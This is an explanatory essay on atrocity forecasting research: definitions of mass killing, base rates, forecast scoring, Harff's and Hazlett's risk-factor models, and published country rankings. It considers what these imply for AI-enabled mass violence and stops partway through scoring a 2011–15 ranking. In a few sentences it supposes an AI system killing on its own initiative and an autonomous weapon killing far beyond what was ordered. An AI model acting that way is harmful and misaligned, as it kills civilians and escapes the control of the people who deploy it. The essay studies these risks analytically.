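# What atrocity forecasting research implies for the risk of AI-enabled mass violence

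## What counts as mass killing and how a forecast is scored

Atrocity forecasting is a field of political science that estimates which countries are at risk of large-scale, deliberate killing of civilians. It took shape in the 1990s, when senior US policymakers requested the State Failure Task Force, a research group later renamed the Political Instability Task Force. The group began work in 1994, and in 1998 the CIA commissioned a study of genocide in particular. The political scientist Barbara Harff published the results in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (2003). She counted nearly 50 genocides and political mass murders since the Second World War and estimated that they killed 12 to 22 million people, more than all the wars of the same period. Since 2014 the Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, has ranked countries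 every year by their risk of a new mass killing.

Mass killing has taken a great deal of human labour. Officials compiled lists of names, commanders planned operations, broadcasters stirred up hatred, and soldiers and militiamen did the killing. AI systems can now do some of that work, which raises the question of whether mass killing will become more likely, or larger, as governments adopt them. Atrocity forecasting offers a starting point because it has decades of recorded cases and published predictions that anyone can check against events. The value of those predictions depends on what the forecasters counted as mass killing and how they scored their forecasts.

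### Three ways of counting

The Early Warning Project counts a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in the same country within a year or less, and the armed group targeted them as members of a specific group. A mass killing is state-led if government forces, or armed groups acting for the government, are responsible, and nonstate-led if rebels or other militias are. Deliberate actions include mass starvation, the confiscation of medical supplies, forced relocation and forced labour if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected widespread death. Civilians who die by accident in a battle do not count. The victims' group can be ethnic, religious, political or economic, or simply the people who live in certain villages, as long as the killers see them as a group. The project therefore includes the killing, since 2016, of people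 in the Philippines accused of using or selling drugs, who would not clearly fit a definition limited to ethnic, religious and political groups.

The Early Warning Project avoids the word "genocide" in its forecasts. Under the 1948 UN convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a forecaster can seldom establish intent. The project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* also gives a tactical reason. Calling something a genocide starts a bitter argument over the label, and the project's staff would rather stay out of it.

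More awkwardly, the definition covers only killing inside one country. According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), the list leaves out the Russian army's deliberate killing of civilians in Ukraine, killings by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, and the killing of civilians in the war between Israel and Hamas. Killing by a foreign force counts only if the force coordinates it closely with the victims' own government. The project's reason is that wars between states have been so rare since 1945 that a statistical model has little to learn from. The project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing* acknowledges that the Holocaust spanned many countries and leaves open changing the rule if wars between states become more common. The exclusion matters a good deal for AI because Ukraine and Gaza are two of the places where armies have used it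 most visibly to select targets.

Harff defines genocides and politicides as sustained policies of a governing elite or its agents (or, in a civil war, of either contending authority) that aim to destroy a group in whole or in part. The perpetrators of a genocide define their victims mainly by communal traits such as ethnicity or religion, while those of a politicide define them mainly by their opposition to the regime. Harff sets no minimum number of deaths, and a few hundred are enough if the policy is sustained and aims at destruction. The killing of about 900 Baha'is, a religious minority, in Iran under Khomeini therefore qualifies as genocide, though the toll is below the Early Warning Project's threshold. The 1982 massacres of Palestinians in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps do not qualify, because they were isolated and brief; the shortest episode on her list is Rwanda in 1994,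 at about 100 days. The killings of Aché Indians in Paraguay between 1962 and 1972 are also excluded, because private groups carried them out without the government's complicity.

Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, record an episode when a formally organised armed force directly kills 25 or more noncombatants in a year and singles out a political, ethnic or religious group, either to destroy it or to make its members fear for its survival. The perpetrator must have a military presence in the country where the victims live, which excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001 but can include killings by an occupying army. The researchers set the death threshold low to include attempts that peacekeepers or other outsiders may have stopped, such as East Timor in 1999 and Libya in 2011. A model trained only on completed genocides may underestimate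 the risk in countries that came close to one. The first version of the dataset lists 201 episodes from 1946 to 2017, and a 2024 update extends it to 2022 (Australian National University, *About the Targeted Mass Killing dataset*).

The three definitions produce quite different lists of cases. For 1955 to 2017, the Political Instability Task Force's list, which follows Harff's definition, has 44 genocides and politicides. Butcher and colleagues, applying their own test of intent and severity, found 72. When they compared the start dates of all their episodes with those of the task force, 24 matched, 147 appeared only in their data and 18 only in the task force's. Most of the 18 reflect disagreement about the year an episode began, but at least five reflect disagreement about whether a targeted killing took place at all. In Angola's civil war, for example, the task force records genocide from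 1975 to 1994 and again from 1998 to 2002. Butcher and colleagues concluded that most of the civilians who died were killed by disease and starvation, and that retreating forces on both sides were as likely to kill their own supporters as anyone else's.

With so few events, disagreements of this size can change what a statistical study finds. Butcher and colleagues ran the same regression on both lists of genocides and politicides. Poorer countries had a significantly higher risk when they used their own list, but national income made no significant difference when they used the task force's.

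### Onsets and the base rate

Most forecasts cover only onsets, meaning the start of new episodes of mass killing. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) sets out the coding rules, under which a new perpetrator or a new group of victims makes a new episode. Once the killing has passed the 1,000-death threshold, the project dates its start to the first year in which the perpetrators killed more than 100 people. The episode ends when they have killed fewer than 100 people a year for three years in a row. By these rules, 21 episodes were ongoing at the end of 2023, the most in twenty years. Two of them, in North Korea and eastern Burma, began in 1948.

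Darfur, in western Sudan, shows how the rule works. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, killed non-Arab civilians there for years with support from the Sudanese state, and the project counted this as part of a state-led mass killing that began in 2003. After the group went to war with the army in April 2023, the project counted its killings as a separate, nonstate-led episode, though the killers and many of the communities they attacked were the same. Later escalation does not count as a new episode. Akinwotu (2026), in *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II*, reported that massacres in the Darfur city of El Fasher had pushed one-sided violence in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide. Under the onset rule, those massacres would most likely count as a continuation of the 2023 episode, and a forecaster would get no credit for predicting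 them.

Forecasts still focus on onsets because prevention has its best chance before the killing starts, and governments already know about the killing in progress. Mass killings also tend to last for years, so anyone can predict that most of this year's will continue into the next, and giving credit for those predictions would make a forecaster look far more skilful than she was. A drawback of scoring only onsets is that the record of them keeps changing. The project recorded a mass killing by Islamist militants in Burkina Faso only in its 2024 review and dated its start to 2019, so anyone who had warned of it in 2019 would have looked wrong for about five years.

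Historically, a new mass killing has begun in about 1.4% of countries each year, or roughly two countries, according to the Early Warning Project. This base rate combines state-led and nonstate-led killing, so the rate for governments alone is lower. It may also be a little high for the present, since it implies a risk of about 2.8% over two years, while the project's model gave the average country a risk of 1.6% for 2024 and 2025 together. Only four of 168 countries (Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan) had a two-year risk above 10%.

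### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters can easily look accurate when the events they predict are rare. Suppose two of 100 countries have an onset of mass killing this year, and a forecaster flags ten countries as high-risk. One onset happens in a flagged country and the other in one she had not flagged.

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | 89 | 90 |
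| **Total** | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The forecaster correctly flagged one country and correctly passed over 89, so her accuracy across the 100 countries is 90%. Someone who says "no" for every country would score 98% without warning anyone.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing regular tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the United States. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* reports that he made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for a tornado, and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% were correct. A critic then pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research body CAWCR.

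Two other measures separate the forecaster from her rival. The true-positive rate is the share of actual onsets that she had flagged, here one of two, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged countries that went on to have an onset, here one of ten, or 10%. The rival's true-positive rate is zero, and his precision is undefined because he flagged nothing. Her precision is five times the 2% base rate in this invented world, so a country on her list was five times as likely to have an onset as a country picked at random. Nine of her ten warnings were still false alarms, and a government that acted on all ten would have to be willing to pay for responding to those nine.

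Both numbers depend on how many countries she flags. Suppose she ranked all 100 by risk, and the two countries that had onsets came 3rd and 21st. Flagging only the top three would raise her precision to 33% and leave the true-positive rate at 50%. Flagging the top 21 would catch both onsets, but her precision would be just under 10%.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen country with an onset ranks above a randomly chosen country without one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the example there are 2 × 98 = 196 such pairs. The country ranked 3rd is above 96 of the 98 countries without an onset, and the country ranked 21st is above 79 of them, so 175 of the 196 pairs are ranked correctly, an AUC of 0.89. Because the AUC does not account for how rare onsets are, a forecaster can have a high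 AUC and still raise nine false alarms for every correct warning.

The AUC also doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate. Doubling every probability would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Calibration is hard to check. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that the Early Warning Project's December 2025 assessment gave India a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026. No outcome in India alone could prove that number right or wrong. Checking it requires collecting many forecasts of about that size and counting how often the event followed, which is slow because there are only about two onsets a year worldwide.

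The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of countries, pᵢ is the probability given to country i, and oᵢ is 1 if an onset happened there and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the forecaster gives each of her ten flagged countries a 10% chance and each of the other 90 a 1% chance, her score is 0.0189. The rival who gives every country zero scores 0.0200, and someone who gives every country the base rate of 2% scores 0.0196.

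All three scores are close to zero, and the forecaster beats the base rate by less than 4%, even though the risk really was higher in the ten countries she flagged. A Brier score for a rare event therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting only the base rate. The Brier score also penalizes overconfidence heavily. If she had given onsets a 100% chance in her ten flagged countries and 0% elsewhere, she would have scored 0.10, five times worse than the man who always says "no".

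All of these measures can make a model look better than it is if its builders apply them to the cases they used to build it, because a model with enough variables can fit the past almost perfectly. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which scores the model on other cases. The Early Warning Project, for instance, builds its model on one span of years and scores it on later ones.

### AI-enabled mass violence

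AI-enabled mass violence is mass killing in which AI does at least one of four tasks. It could find victims, for example by combining phone records, camera footage and population registers into lists of people to arrest or attack. It could plan operations, including choosing targets and scheduling attacks. It could persuade people to take part, through propaganda or messages written for an individual soldier or neighbour. Or it could kill, with weapons that select and attack people without a human decision each time. A campaign would therefore count if software drew up the lists of victims and people did all the shooting.

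Onset forecasts would capture only some of these changes. A tool that makes a ruler more willing to begin a mass killing would eventually add onsets to the data, but one that makes an existing campaign deadlier would not, because each episode counts once whatever its size. On Harff's list, the politicide in Congo in 1964 and 1965, with 1,000 to 10,000 victims, and the one in Cambodia, with 1.9 to 3.5 million, are one case each.

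The existing definitions of mass killing apply without change when a government uses AI to kill, because they do not depend on the tools used. People still make the decisions, so the country's history, institutions and wars remain relevant evidence about what they will do. An AI system that killed on its own initiative would fit none of the definitions, however many people died, because the perpetrator has to be an armed group for the Early Warning Project, a state or rival authority for Harff, and a formally organised armed force for Butcher and colleagues. There are also no past cases of an AI system doing this from which to estimate a base rate.

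An intermediate case is a government that deploys an autonomous weapon, which then kills far more widely than anyone ordered. Under the Early Warning Project's test for deliberate action, whether this would count as a mass killing depends on whether the government was trying to coerce a civilian population and whether it could reasonably have expected widespread death.

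## Country comparisons: the conditions that precede state-led mass killing

Governments rarely commit genocide or politicide, even during a civil war or after a coup. In her 2003 study Harff looked for what set apart the crises in which they did. She took 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, all from the State Failure Task Force's records. Genocide or politicide occurred in 35 of them and not in the other 91. (Her list of episodes has 37 entries, but she merged two in Uganda and two in Pakistan because they came less than two years apart.)

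Harff wanted to know why genocide happened in Rwanda and Sudan but not in Liberia or Nigeria, which had also been through violent upheaval. She left out countries at peace because genocide almost never begins there, and comparing Rwanda with France or Canada would show only that stable countries are safer than unstable ones. All but one of the 37 episodes began during or just after a political upheaval. Twenty-four coincided with ethnic wars, 14 with revolutionary wars, and 14 followed abrupt regime changes, with some episodes counted more than once. The exception was Syria, whose government attacked the Muslim Brotherhood in 1981 and 1982 over a rebellion too small for the task force to count as a revolutionary war.

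Harff used a case-control design, a method from epidemiology. Researchers studying a rare disease compare people who have it with similar people who do not, and check which earlier conditions were more common among the sick. Harff's cases were the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide, and her controls were the other 91. She then used logistic regression to estimate how much each condition changes the odds of genocide or politicide when the other conditions are held constant. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 0.25.

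### Six risk factors

Harff's final model has six factors. Each factor's odds ratio is how many times as high the odds of genocide or politicide were in crises with the riskier condition as in crises without it.

| Factor | Riskier condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Political upheaval | More war and regime crisis over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |
| Prior genocide | A genocide or politicide in the same country since 1955 | 3.39 |
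| Ideology | Ruling elite holds an exclusionary ideology | 2.55 |
| Regime type | Autocracy rather than partial or full democracy | 3.40 |
| Ethnicity of the elite | Leaders come mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Trade openness | Imports and exports small relative to the economy | 2.58 |

Harff's main table lists an odds ratio of 3.50 for autocracy, but her regression coefficient of 1.223 corresponds to 3.40. All six factors were significant at the 10% level, and three were significant at the 5% level.

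Her explanations concern what rulers fear and what they can get away with. Long upheaval makes rulers feel threatened and gives them openings to get rid of opponents. Officials and soldiers who have used mass killing once may come to see it as a normal response to threats. Autocrats face few institutions that can block their decisions. An elite drawn from a minority has reason to fear the rest of the population. Leaders whose economy depends on trade have more to lose if other countries object.

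Ideology is the factor that depends most on the researcher's judgement. Harff defined an exclusionary ideology as a belief system whose overriding purpose justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. She applied the label to strict Marxist-Leninist states, Islamic states governed by sharia such as Iran and Saudi Arabia, the fiercely anticommunist military regimes of Latin America, apartheid South Africa, and secular nationalist governments that barred religious movements from politics, such as Turkey's. A separate team repeated the coding and settled disagreements by consulting further sources.

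The odds ratios multiply. A country in crisis with none of the six factors had an estimated 2.8% chance of genocide or politicide, or odds of 0.029. Autocracy alone multiplies those odds by 3.40, to 0.098, a probability of 9%, the highest for any single factor. All six together multiply the odds by about 330, to 9.5, a probability of 90%. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 35 cases. For example, Harff's estimate for a country with high upheaval, a minority elite, low trade and autocracy was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 77%.

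Harff counted any crisis with an estimated probability of 25% or more as a predicted genocide. At that threshold, the model correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and politicides (74%) and 66 of the 91 other crises (73%). The remaining 25 crises were false alarms, so only about half of the crises it flagged had a genocide or politicide. These figures measure how well the model fits the cases she used to build it.

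The nine cases the model missed were Sudan in 1956, Iraq in 1963, Uganda and the Philippines in 1972, Chile in 1973, Afghanistan in 1978, El Salvador in 1980, Sri Lanka in 1989 and Yugoslavia in 1992. Harff attributed five of these misses to timing. In Sudan, Afghanistan and El Salvador, the killing began after the year she had assigned to the onset. For Chile and the Philippines, she used data from the year before onset, when both were still democracies. Chile became a dictatorship when Augusto Pinochet seized power, and the Philippines when Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law. Harff wrote that the model would have identified 89% of the genocides if these five cases counted as correct.

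That is too generous if the purpose is to forecast. Someone assessing Chile in 1972 would have had the same data and made the same mistake. A ruler can remove the constraints on his power within months, and a yearly dataset will record the change only afterward.

Some of the model's false alarms seem more justified in hindsight. It rated Indonesia high-risk in 1997, and in Harff's view only international intervention in East Timor two years later prevented a return to genocidal killing there.

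Several conditions that scholars had long linked to genocide made no clear difference. Ethnic diversity did not distinguish the 35 crises that led to genocide from the 91 that did not. Discrimination against minorities was associated with higher risk, as expected, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. Infant mortality, which Harff used as a measure of poverty, had an odds ratio of 0.94, practically no effect. Poor countries were more likely to fall into crisis, but their crises were no more likely to lead to genocide than those of richer countries.

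### What the probabilities mean

Harff's factors became a standard checklist, and campaign groups such as Minority Rights Group International drew on them for their watch lists. In *New Lessons Learned?* (2011), the political scientist Chad Hazlett then examined what the model's probabilities referred to and concluded that they had no clear meaning.

The problem with Harff's model is that it mixes data suited to two different forecasts. For crises that led to genocide, Harff used data from the year before the killing, which could be well into the crisis. For the rest, she used data from some point between the year before the crisis began and three years after. Data from the year before a genocide suit a forecast for the coming year, while data from the start of a crisis suit a forecast for the crisis as a whole. Harff described the model in one place as estimating the chance that genocide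 begins one year later, and in another as distinguishing crises that lead to genocide from those that do not.

A model fitted to Harff's data greatly overstates the risk of genocide in the coming year. Hazlett calculated that it predicts about eight times too many genocides when applied year by year. The data have one row for each crisis, and 35 of the 126 crises, or 28%, ended in genocide. But countries spent more than 1,000 years in crisis over the period, counting each country's years separately, so genocide began in fewer than 3.5% of those years.

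Statisticians have a standard correction for samples in which the rare event is too common. It rescales the odds by the ratio between the real frequency and the frequency in the sample:

corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds ÷ sample odds)

Harff's 52% for a country with four risk factors falls to about 9% when adjusted for the real frequency of 3.5%. The real frequency is odds of 0.035 / 0.965 = 0.036, and the frequency in the sample is odds of 35 / 91 = 0.385, so the real odds are 0.094 times the sample odds. Harff's 52% is odds of 0.52 / 0.48 = 1.083. Multiplying by 0.094 gives odds of 0.102, which is a probability of 0.102 / 1.102, or about 9%.

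The same arithmetic applies to her other estimates.

| Risk factors present | Harff's estimate | Corrected, for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| High upheaval and low trade | 11% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus autocracy | 30% | 3.9% |
| The same, plus a minority elite | 52% | 9% |
| The same, plus a prior genocide | 79% | 26% |
| All six | 90% | 46% |

Statisticians call this an intercept correction because multiplying every country's odds by the same number lowers only the regression's constant term, or intercept. The odds ratios and the ranking of countries stay the same. The corrected figures still differ widely between countries in crisis, and they imply that a country with most of the warning signs will usually get through any given year without a genocide.

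Hazlett doesn't think the correction fully repairs Harff's model. The correction assumes that the controls are a random sample of all crisis years in which no genocide followed, but Harff took one year from each crisis that never led to genocide and none of the earlier, genocide-free years from crises that eventually did. Her model was therefore never fitted to distinguish the year before a genocide from earlier years in the same country, when the government and the war may have looked much the same. Hazlett had trouble with this distinction in his own model, which forecast risk for the coming year. It put Iraq's risk above 10% in every year of a crisis that began in 1980, but Harff's list dates the start of the politicide to 1988, so Iraq alone produced eight false alarms. Lowering the constant term cannot make up for the years missing from Harff's data, so the 9% should be taken as an order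 of magnitude.

His own remedy was to measure every factor in the year before each crisis began and estimate the chance that genocide would occur at some point before the crisis ended. An analyst could use such a model at the start of a crisis, without knowing how it will turn out.

With the timing corrected, two of Harff's six factors were no longer statistically distinguishable from no effect. The odds ratio for prior genocide fell from 3.39 to about 1.8, and the one for a minority elite fell from 2.56 to about 1.6. Removing both did not change the model's accuracy at the 25% threshold. Autocracy, exclusionary ideology and low trade openness remained predictive, as did upheaval, though more weakly.

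The loss of prior genocide as a predictor is surprising, but the data may partly explain it. A country that had no crisis between 1955 and the one in question counts as having no prior genocide, although nobody knows what its government would have done in an earlier crisis. With only 33 genocides in the corrected data, a modest effect would also be hard to detect. Hazlett's result is good evidence that these two factors are not strong warning signs once a crisis is under way, but weaker evidence that they have no effect.

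### Armies, constraints and guerrilla war

Hazlett also proposed a new "strategic" model. Most of the episodes on Harff's list are politicides, and Hazlett argued that governments often choose genocide to defeat a challenge. The rulers most likely to choose it would be those who face a serious threat, have few other ways to defeat it, and answer to nobody.

He kept ideology and trade openness from Harff's model and added variables for whether the crisis began with a war, how much iron and steel the country produced (a rough measure of state strength), the size of the army, and the strength of constraints on the executive. He also separated full autocracies from anocracies, which fall between autocracy and democracy, and found that both had a higher risk of genocide than democracies. The risk was also higher in crises that began with a war than in those that began with a coup or other regime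 change, and lower in countries that produced more iron and steel.

The link between army size and genocide depended on how constrained the ruler was. Under weakly constrained rulers, the odds of genocide were about five times as high in countries with more than 35,000 troops as in countries with fewer. Under more constrained rulers, the odds were about a fifth as high in the countries with larger armies as in those with smaller ones. Michael Colaresi and Sabine Carey reported a similar pattern in 2008. One interpretation is that a weakly constrained ruler can turn a strong army on civilians, while a more constrained government is more likely to use one to protect them.

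The same model calls for some caution because, with regime type and army size held constant, it linked stronger constraints to a higher risk of genocide, the reverse of what Hazlett expected. Constraints and regime type overlap so heavily that a regression on 124 crises probably cannot separate their effects. In his model for the coming year, stronger constraints went with lower risk, as the theory predicts, and the army pattern appeared again. The strategic model classified 85% of crises correctly, against 77% for the corrected version of Harff's, though its lead shrank when he tested both on cases he had held back.

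A more recent study, *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* (Chae 2025), found a similar pattern for killing on a smaller scale. It examined 60 governments fighting 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011, and measured military capacity by combining the number of troops, military spending and spending per soldier. Military capacity alone had no relationship with whether a government killed civilians. When the model let the effect vary by regime type, raising capacity from the average to one standard deviation above it increased the probability of such killing by 28 percentage points in a full dictatorship and lowered it by 9 points in a full democracy.

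Chae found a similar split by ethnicity. The same increase raised the probability by about 16 points when the rebels came from an ethnic group shut out of political power, and lowered it by 6 points otherwise. He attributes both results to political consequences, arguing that a government that faces none for killing certain civilians will use a better army to kill more of them. But he counted any year in which a government deliberately killed at least 25 civilians, and the threshold for a mass killing is 1,000 deaths, so the finding may not apply to the largest campaigns.

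Neither study explains why a government would think that killing civilians helps it win. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, offered an answer for guerrilla wars. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often rely on local people for supplies, so a government that cannot beat them has an incentive to attack those people instead. In the paper's data on 147 wars from 1945 to 2000, mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong civilian support or posed a major military threat to the regime.

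The killing in that study was on a very different scale from Chae's. Valentino and his co-authors counted only cases with more than 50,000 deaths, according to Hoeffler's (2016) survey of cross-country research, *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*. Hoeffler also reports their own caution that people may support guerrillas because the government has already been killing them. The support would then be partly a result of the violence it seems to predict. Chae reports no consensus on whether guerrilla wars lead to more mass violence than conventional ones, and cites a 2018 study by Daniel Krcmaric on the other side of the debate.

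Guerrilla war is also hard to use as a predictor. Hazlett left it out of his model because nobody can be sure at the start of a crisis that the rebels will fight as guerrillas.

### Findings that recur across studies

With so few cases and so many plausible explanations, a researcher can usually find some combination of variables in which a favourite factor looks important. *What Drives State-Sponsored Violence?* (Freire and Uzonyi, 2018) tested for this by applying two methods to 40 variables from earlier research, using data on 177 countries from 1945 to 2013. Extreme bounds analysis reruns the same regression with different combinations of other variables and checks whether a result holds. A random forest builds many decision trees, each on a different part of the data, and measures how much each variable contributes to their combined predictions.

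Few of the 40 variables proved robust. Constraints on the government were among those that did, and they were associated with less killing. Past atrocities were associated with more killing, and wealthy, stable democracies tended to avoid mass killing altogether.

Hoeffler reached a similar view from the published studies, in which civil war is the most reliable predictor. About 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during wars within a state. Past atrocities and measures of democracy or political institutions also recur as predictors, but less consistently. Some researchers argue that a broad label such as "autocracy" hides important differences. Many autocracies never commit mass murder, and Aysegul Aydin and Scott Gates found that killings occur mainly where no constitutional checks limit the ruler. Their result agrees with Freire and Uzonyi's, and the interaction with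 army size in Hazlett's models also suggests that constraints matter.

Freire and Uzonyi found prior atrocity to be a robust predictor when comparing countries in general, while Hazlett found that it added nothing when comparing only countries already in crisis. A history of mass killing may therefore help to identify countries where a crisis is likely but add little once one has started.

Exclusionary ideology was a significant predictor in Harff's model and in all of Hazlett's. Hazlett used Harff's cases and her coding of which elites held such an ideology, so his results add less support than an independent study would.

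Findings conflict on other popular explanations. Researchers using the same index of ethnic diversity have variously found no relationship with mass atrocities, a positive one and a negative one. Harff and Hazlett each found that low trade openness predicted genocide, but Matthew Krain found no effect of a country's share of world trade, and Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman found no effect of trade in their data on violence against civilians. Some studies link higher national income to lower risk, while others find no relationship. The comparison of case lists by Butcher and his colleagues showed that the result can depend on which episodes a researcher counts.

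Someone who only wants to rank countries can afford to be less choosy about variables. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, its assessment for 2025 and 2026, draws on 30. They fall into five groups:

- basic characteristics of the country, such as population, region, infant mortality and years since independence
- war and conflict, including battle deaths, coup attempts in the past five years, and past and ongoing mass killings
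- human rights and civil liberties, including censorship, political killings, repression of civil society, and the share of the population that faces discrimination
- governance, including bans on political parties, changes to the courts, and rule by a minority
- the economy and society, where the two variables are growth in income per person and ethnic diversity

Several of these variables were not predictive in the studies above. Ethnic diversity and infant mortality made no difference in Harff's study, but she compared only countries already in crisis. The Early Warning Project ranks every country, whether at war or at peace, so it can also use variables that help predict the crisis itself.

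None of the 30 variables measures the size of the army, its weapons or the state's capacity for surveillance. A government that bought an AI system to track its opponents would move up the list only if it also did something the model measures, such as banning a party or killing more of its critics.

All of these factors change slowly, so they are of limited use for explaining when killing starts. A separate line of research, including *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing* (Chesler and Verdeja, 2025), examines the events that set killing off, such as battlefield losses and coups. Harff wanted to test whether private militias and paramilitary units also raise the risk, but had no comparable historical data.

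### Predictors and causes

A predictor is anything that helps distinguish high-risk countries from low-risk ones. A cause is something that would change the risk if it were altered on its own. Infant mortality helps predict mass killing, but infant deaths do not make a government massacre people. The State Failure researchers found infant mortality a good stand-in for many measures of living standards, and the Early Warning Project uses it to rank countries. A vaccination campaign that halved infant deaths would lower a country's estimated risk, but its government could remain just as likely to commit mass killing.

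Hoeffler calls the variables in her survey "correlates" rather than causes, because very few of the studies deal with the possibility that cause runs in the opposite direction. A mass killing wrecks the economy, for example, and the resulting poverty may raise the risk of another. The effects of democracy and income are also hard to separate, because rich countries tend to be democratic. When William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat included income in their analysis of mass killings since 1820, the effect of democracy was no longer statistically significant. Such data cannot show whether elections, wealth, or something that tends to produce both protects people.

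Trade openness may not itself restrain mass killing. Harff suggested that leaders who depend on trade have more to lose from killing, but she also described openness as a sensitive indicator of whether an elite is willing to keep to the rule of law. If openness is only a sign of that willingness, forcing a violent government to lower its tariffs would not reduce the risk.

Whether a predictor is associated with higher or lower risk can depend on the period being forecast. In Hazlett's model for the crisis as a whole, war at the outset was associated with a higher risk of genocide. In his model for the coming year, the risk was lower after a year with war (about 0.8%) than after a year without (2.5%). He attributes this to duration. Crisis years with a war under way came, on average, 12 years into the crisis, and those without came in its first few months. A long war has many years in which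 genocide could begin, so the risk over the whole war can be high while the risk in any one year is low. The second result does not show that starting a war would protect civilians.

The models also miss causes that researchers have not measured. Hazlett found that the yearly risk of genocide for an otherwise average country in crisis fell from about 3% in the mid-1970s to under 0.5% in the 2000s. No single factor in his model could account for a drop that large. He listed possible explanations, including sanctions, more mediation by outsiders and wider media coverage, but could not tell which were responsible. He concluded that genocide was becoming far less likely. The Early Warning Project recorded a twenty-year high in ongoing mass killings for 2023, which is a reason not to project that decline forward, although the project counts a broader set of events.

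Researchers can sometimes isolate a cause by finding something that varied by accident. David Yanagizawa-Drott did this for propaganda in the Rwandan genocide. Hills kept some villages from receiving the radio station that broadcast hate speech against the Tutsi, and whether a village had reception had little to do with how violent its people were. Hoeffler reports that he found more militia violence in the villages with reception. This is much better evidence of cause than comparisons of countries, but she points out that this kind of accidental variation is hard to find between whole states.

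All this limits what anyone can infer about AI. Harff's odds ratio of 3.40 for autocracy does not estimate how much the risk in one country would change if its institutions lost their power. It comes from comparing autocracies with other countries, which also differed in wealth, history and much else that her six factors leave out. Suppose that surveillance software allowed a president to ignore the courts and the legislature, so that a partial democracy came to work like an autocracy. For a country in crisis with high upheaval and low trade, multiplying the odds by 3.40 would raise Harff's estimate from 11% to 30%, but the real effect could be larger or smaller.

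More mass killing in countries that had bought AI for policing or war would not be enough to show that the AI contributed to it. Governments that fear a revolt have a reason to buy surveillance systems and, in some cases, a reason to kill, so the purchases and the killing could rise together even if the software made no difference.

AI could still matter even though no forecasting model includes it. A model can estimate the effects only of conditions that varied in its data, and governments had no such systems in the decades that Harff and Hazlett studied. Theory also does not settle whether AI would raise or lower the risk. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat argued that economic development could do both, because higher living standards give a society more to lose from killing while advances in technology and organisation make violence easier.

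AI could also change the relationships that the models rely on. Hazlett's army variable counts soldiers, because in his period a government needed people to carry out mass killing. If weapons and software took over much of that work, a ruler with 20,000 troops might be able to do what once took 100,000, and the model would still classify his army as small.

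## How well published country risk rankings have predicted mass killing

Harff tested her model on the same crises she had used to build it. A harder test is to check a ranking against events that happened after it was published, or against other data not used to build it. Researchers rarely publish forecasts that can be tested this way, and Benjamin Goldsmith and Charles Butcher note in *Genocide Forecasting* that researchers check them afterwards even more rarely. Three sets of rankings allow some checking: those from the Atrocity Forecasting Project, an academic team that includes Goldsmith and Butcher; from Harff and her collaborator Ted Gurr; and from the Early Warning Project.

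### The Atrocity Forecasting Project's list for 2011–15

In August 2012 the Atrocity Forecasting Project named the 15 countries it thought most likely to see a new genocide or politicide, by Harff's definitions, between 2011 and 2015. The Central African Republic came first, Myanmar sixth, Syria eleventh and Libya fifteenth. The team had ranked 142 countries, at war and at peace, using 19 variables. These included slow-changing ones, such as infant mortality and ethnic divisions, and ones that can change within a year, such as elections, wars in neighbouring countries and the use of guerrilla tactics. The team used a generalized additive model, which is related to logistic regression but lets a variable's effect follow a curve. Earlier versions had done well on years that the team held back from fitting, with an AUC of 0.89 for 1988 to 2003 and 0.92 for 1990 to 2010.

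Goldsmith and Butcher scored the list against three records of what happened. The first was public warnings by the UN's special advisers on genocide prevention and the responsibility to protect. The second was the list of countries that Genocide Watch, a campaign group, had moved up to its "extermination" stage. The third was the Political Instability Task Force's list of genocides and politicides, the same kind of event used to train the model.

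| Record of events, 2011–15 | Countries with an event | Of these, on the list of 15 | True-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | 12 | 4 | 33% | 0.86 |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 | 44% | 0.81 |
| Political Instability Task Force | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.96 |

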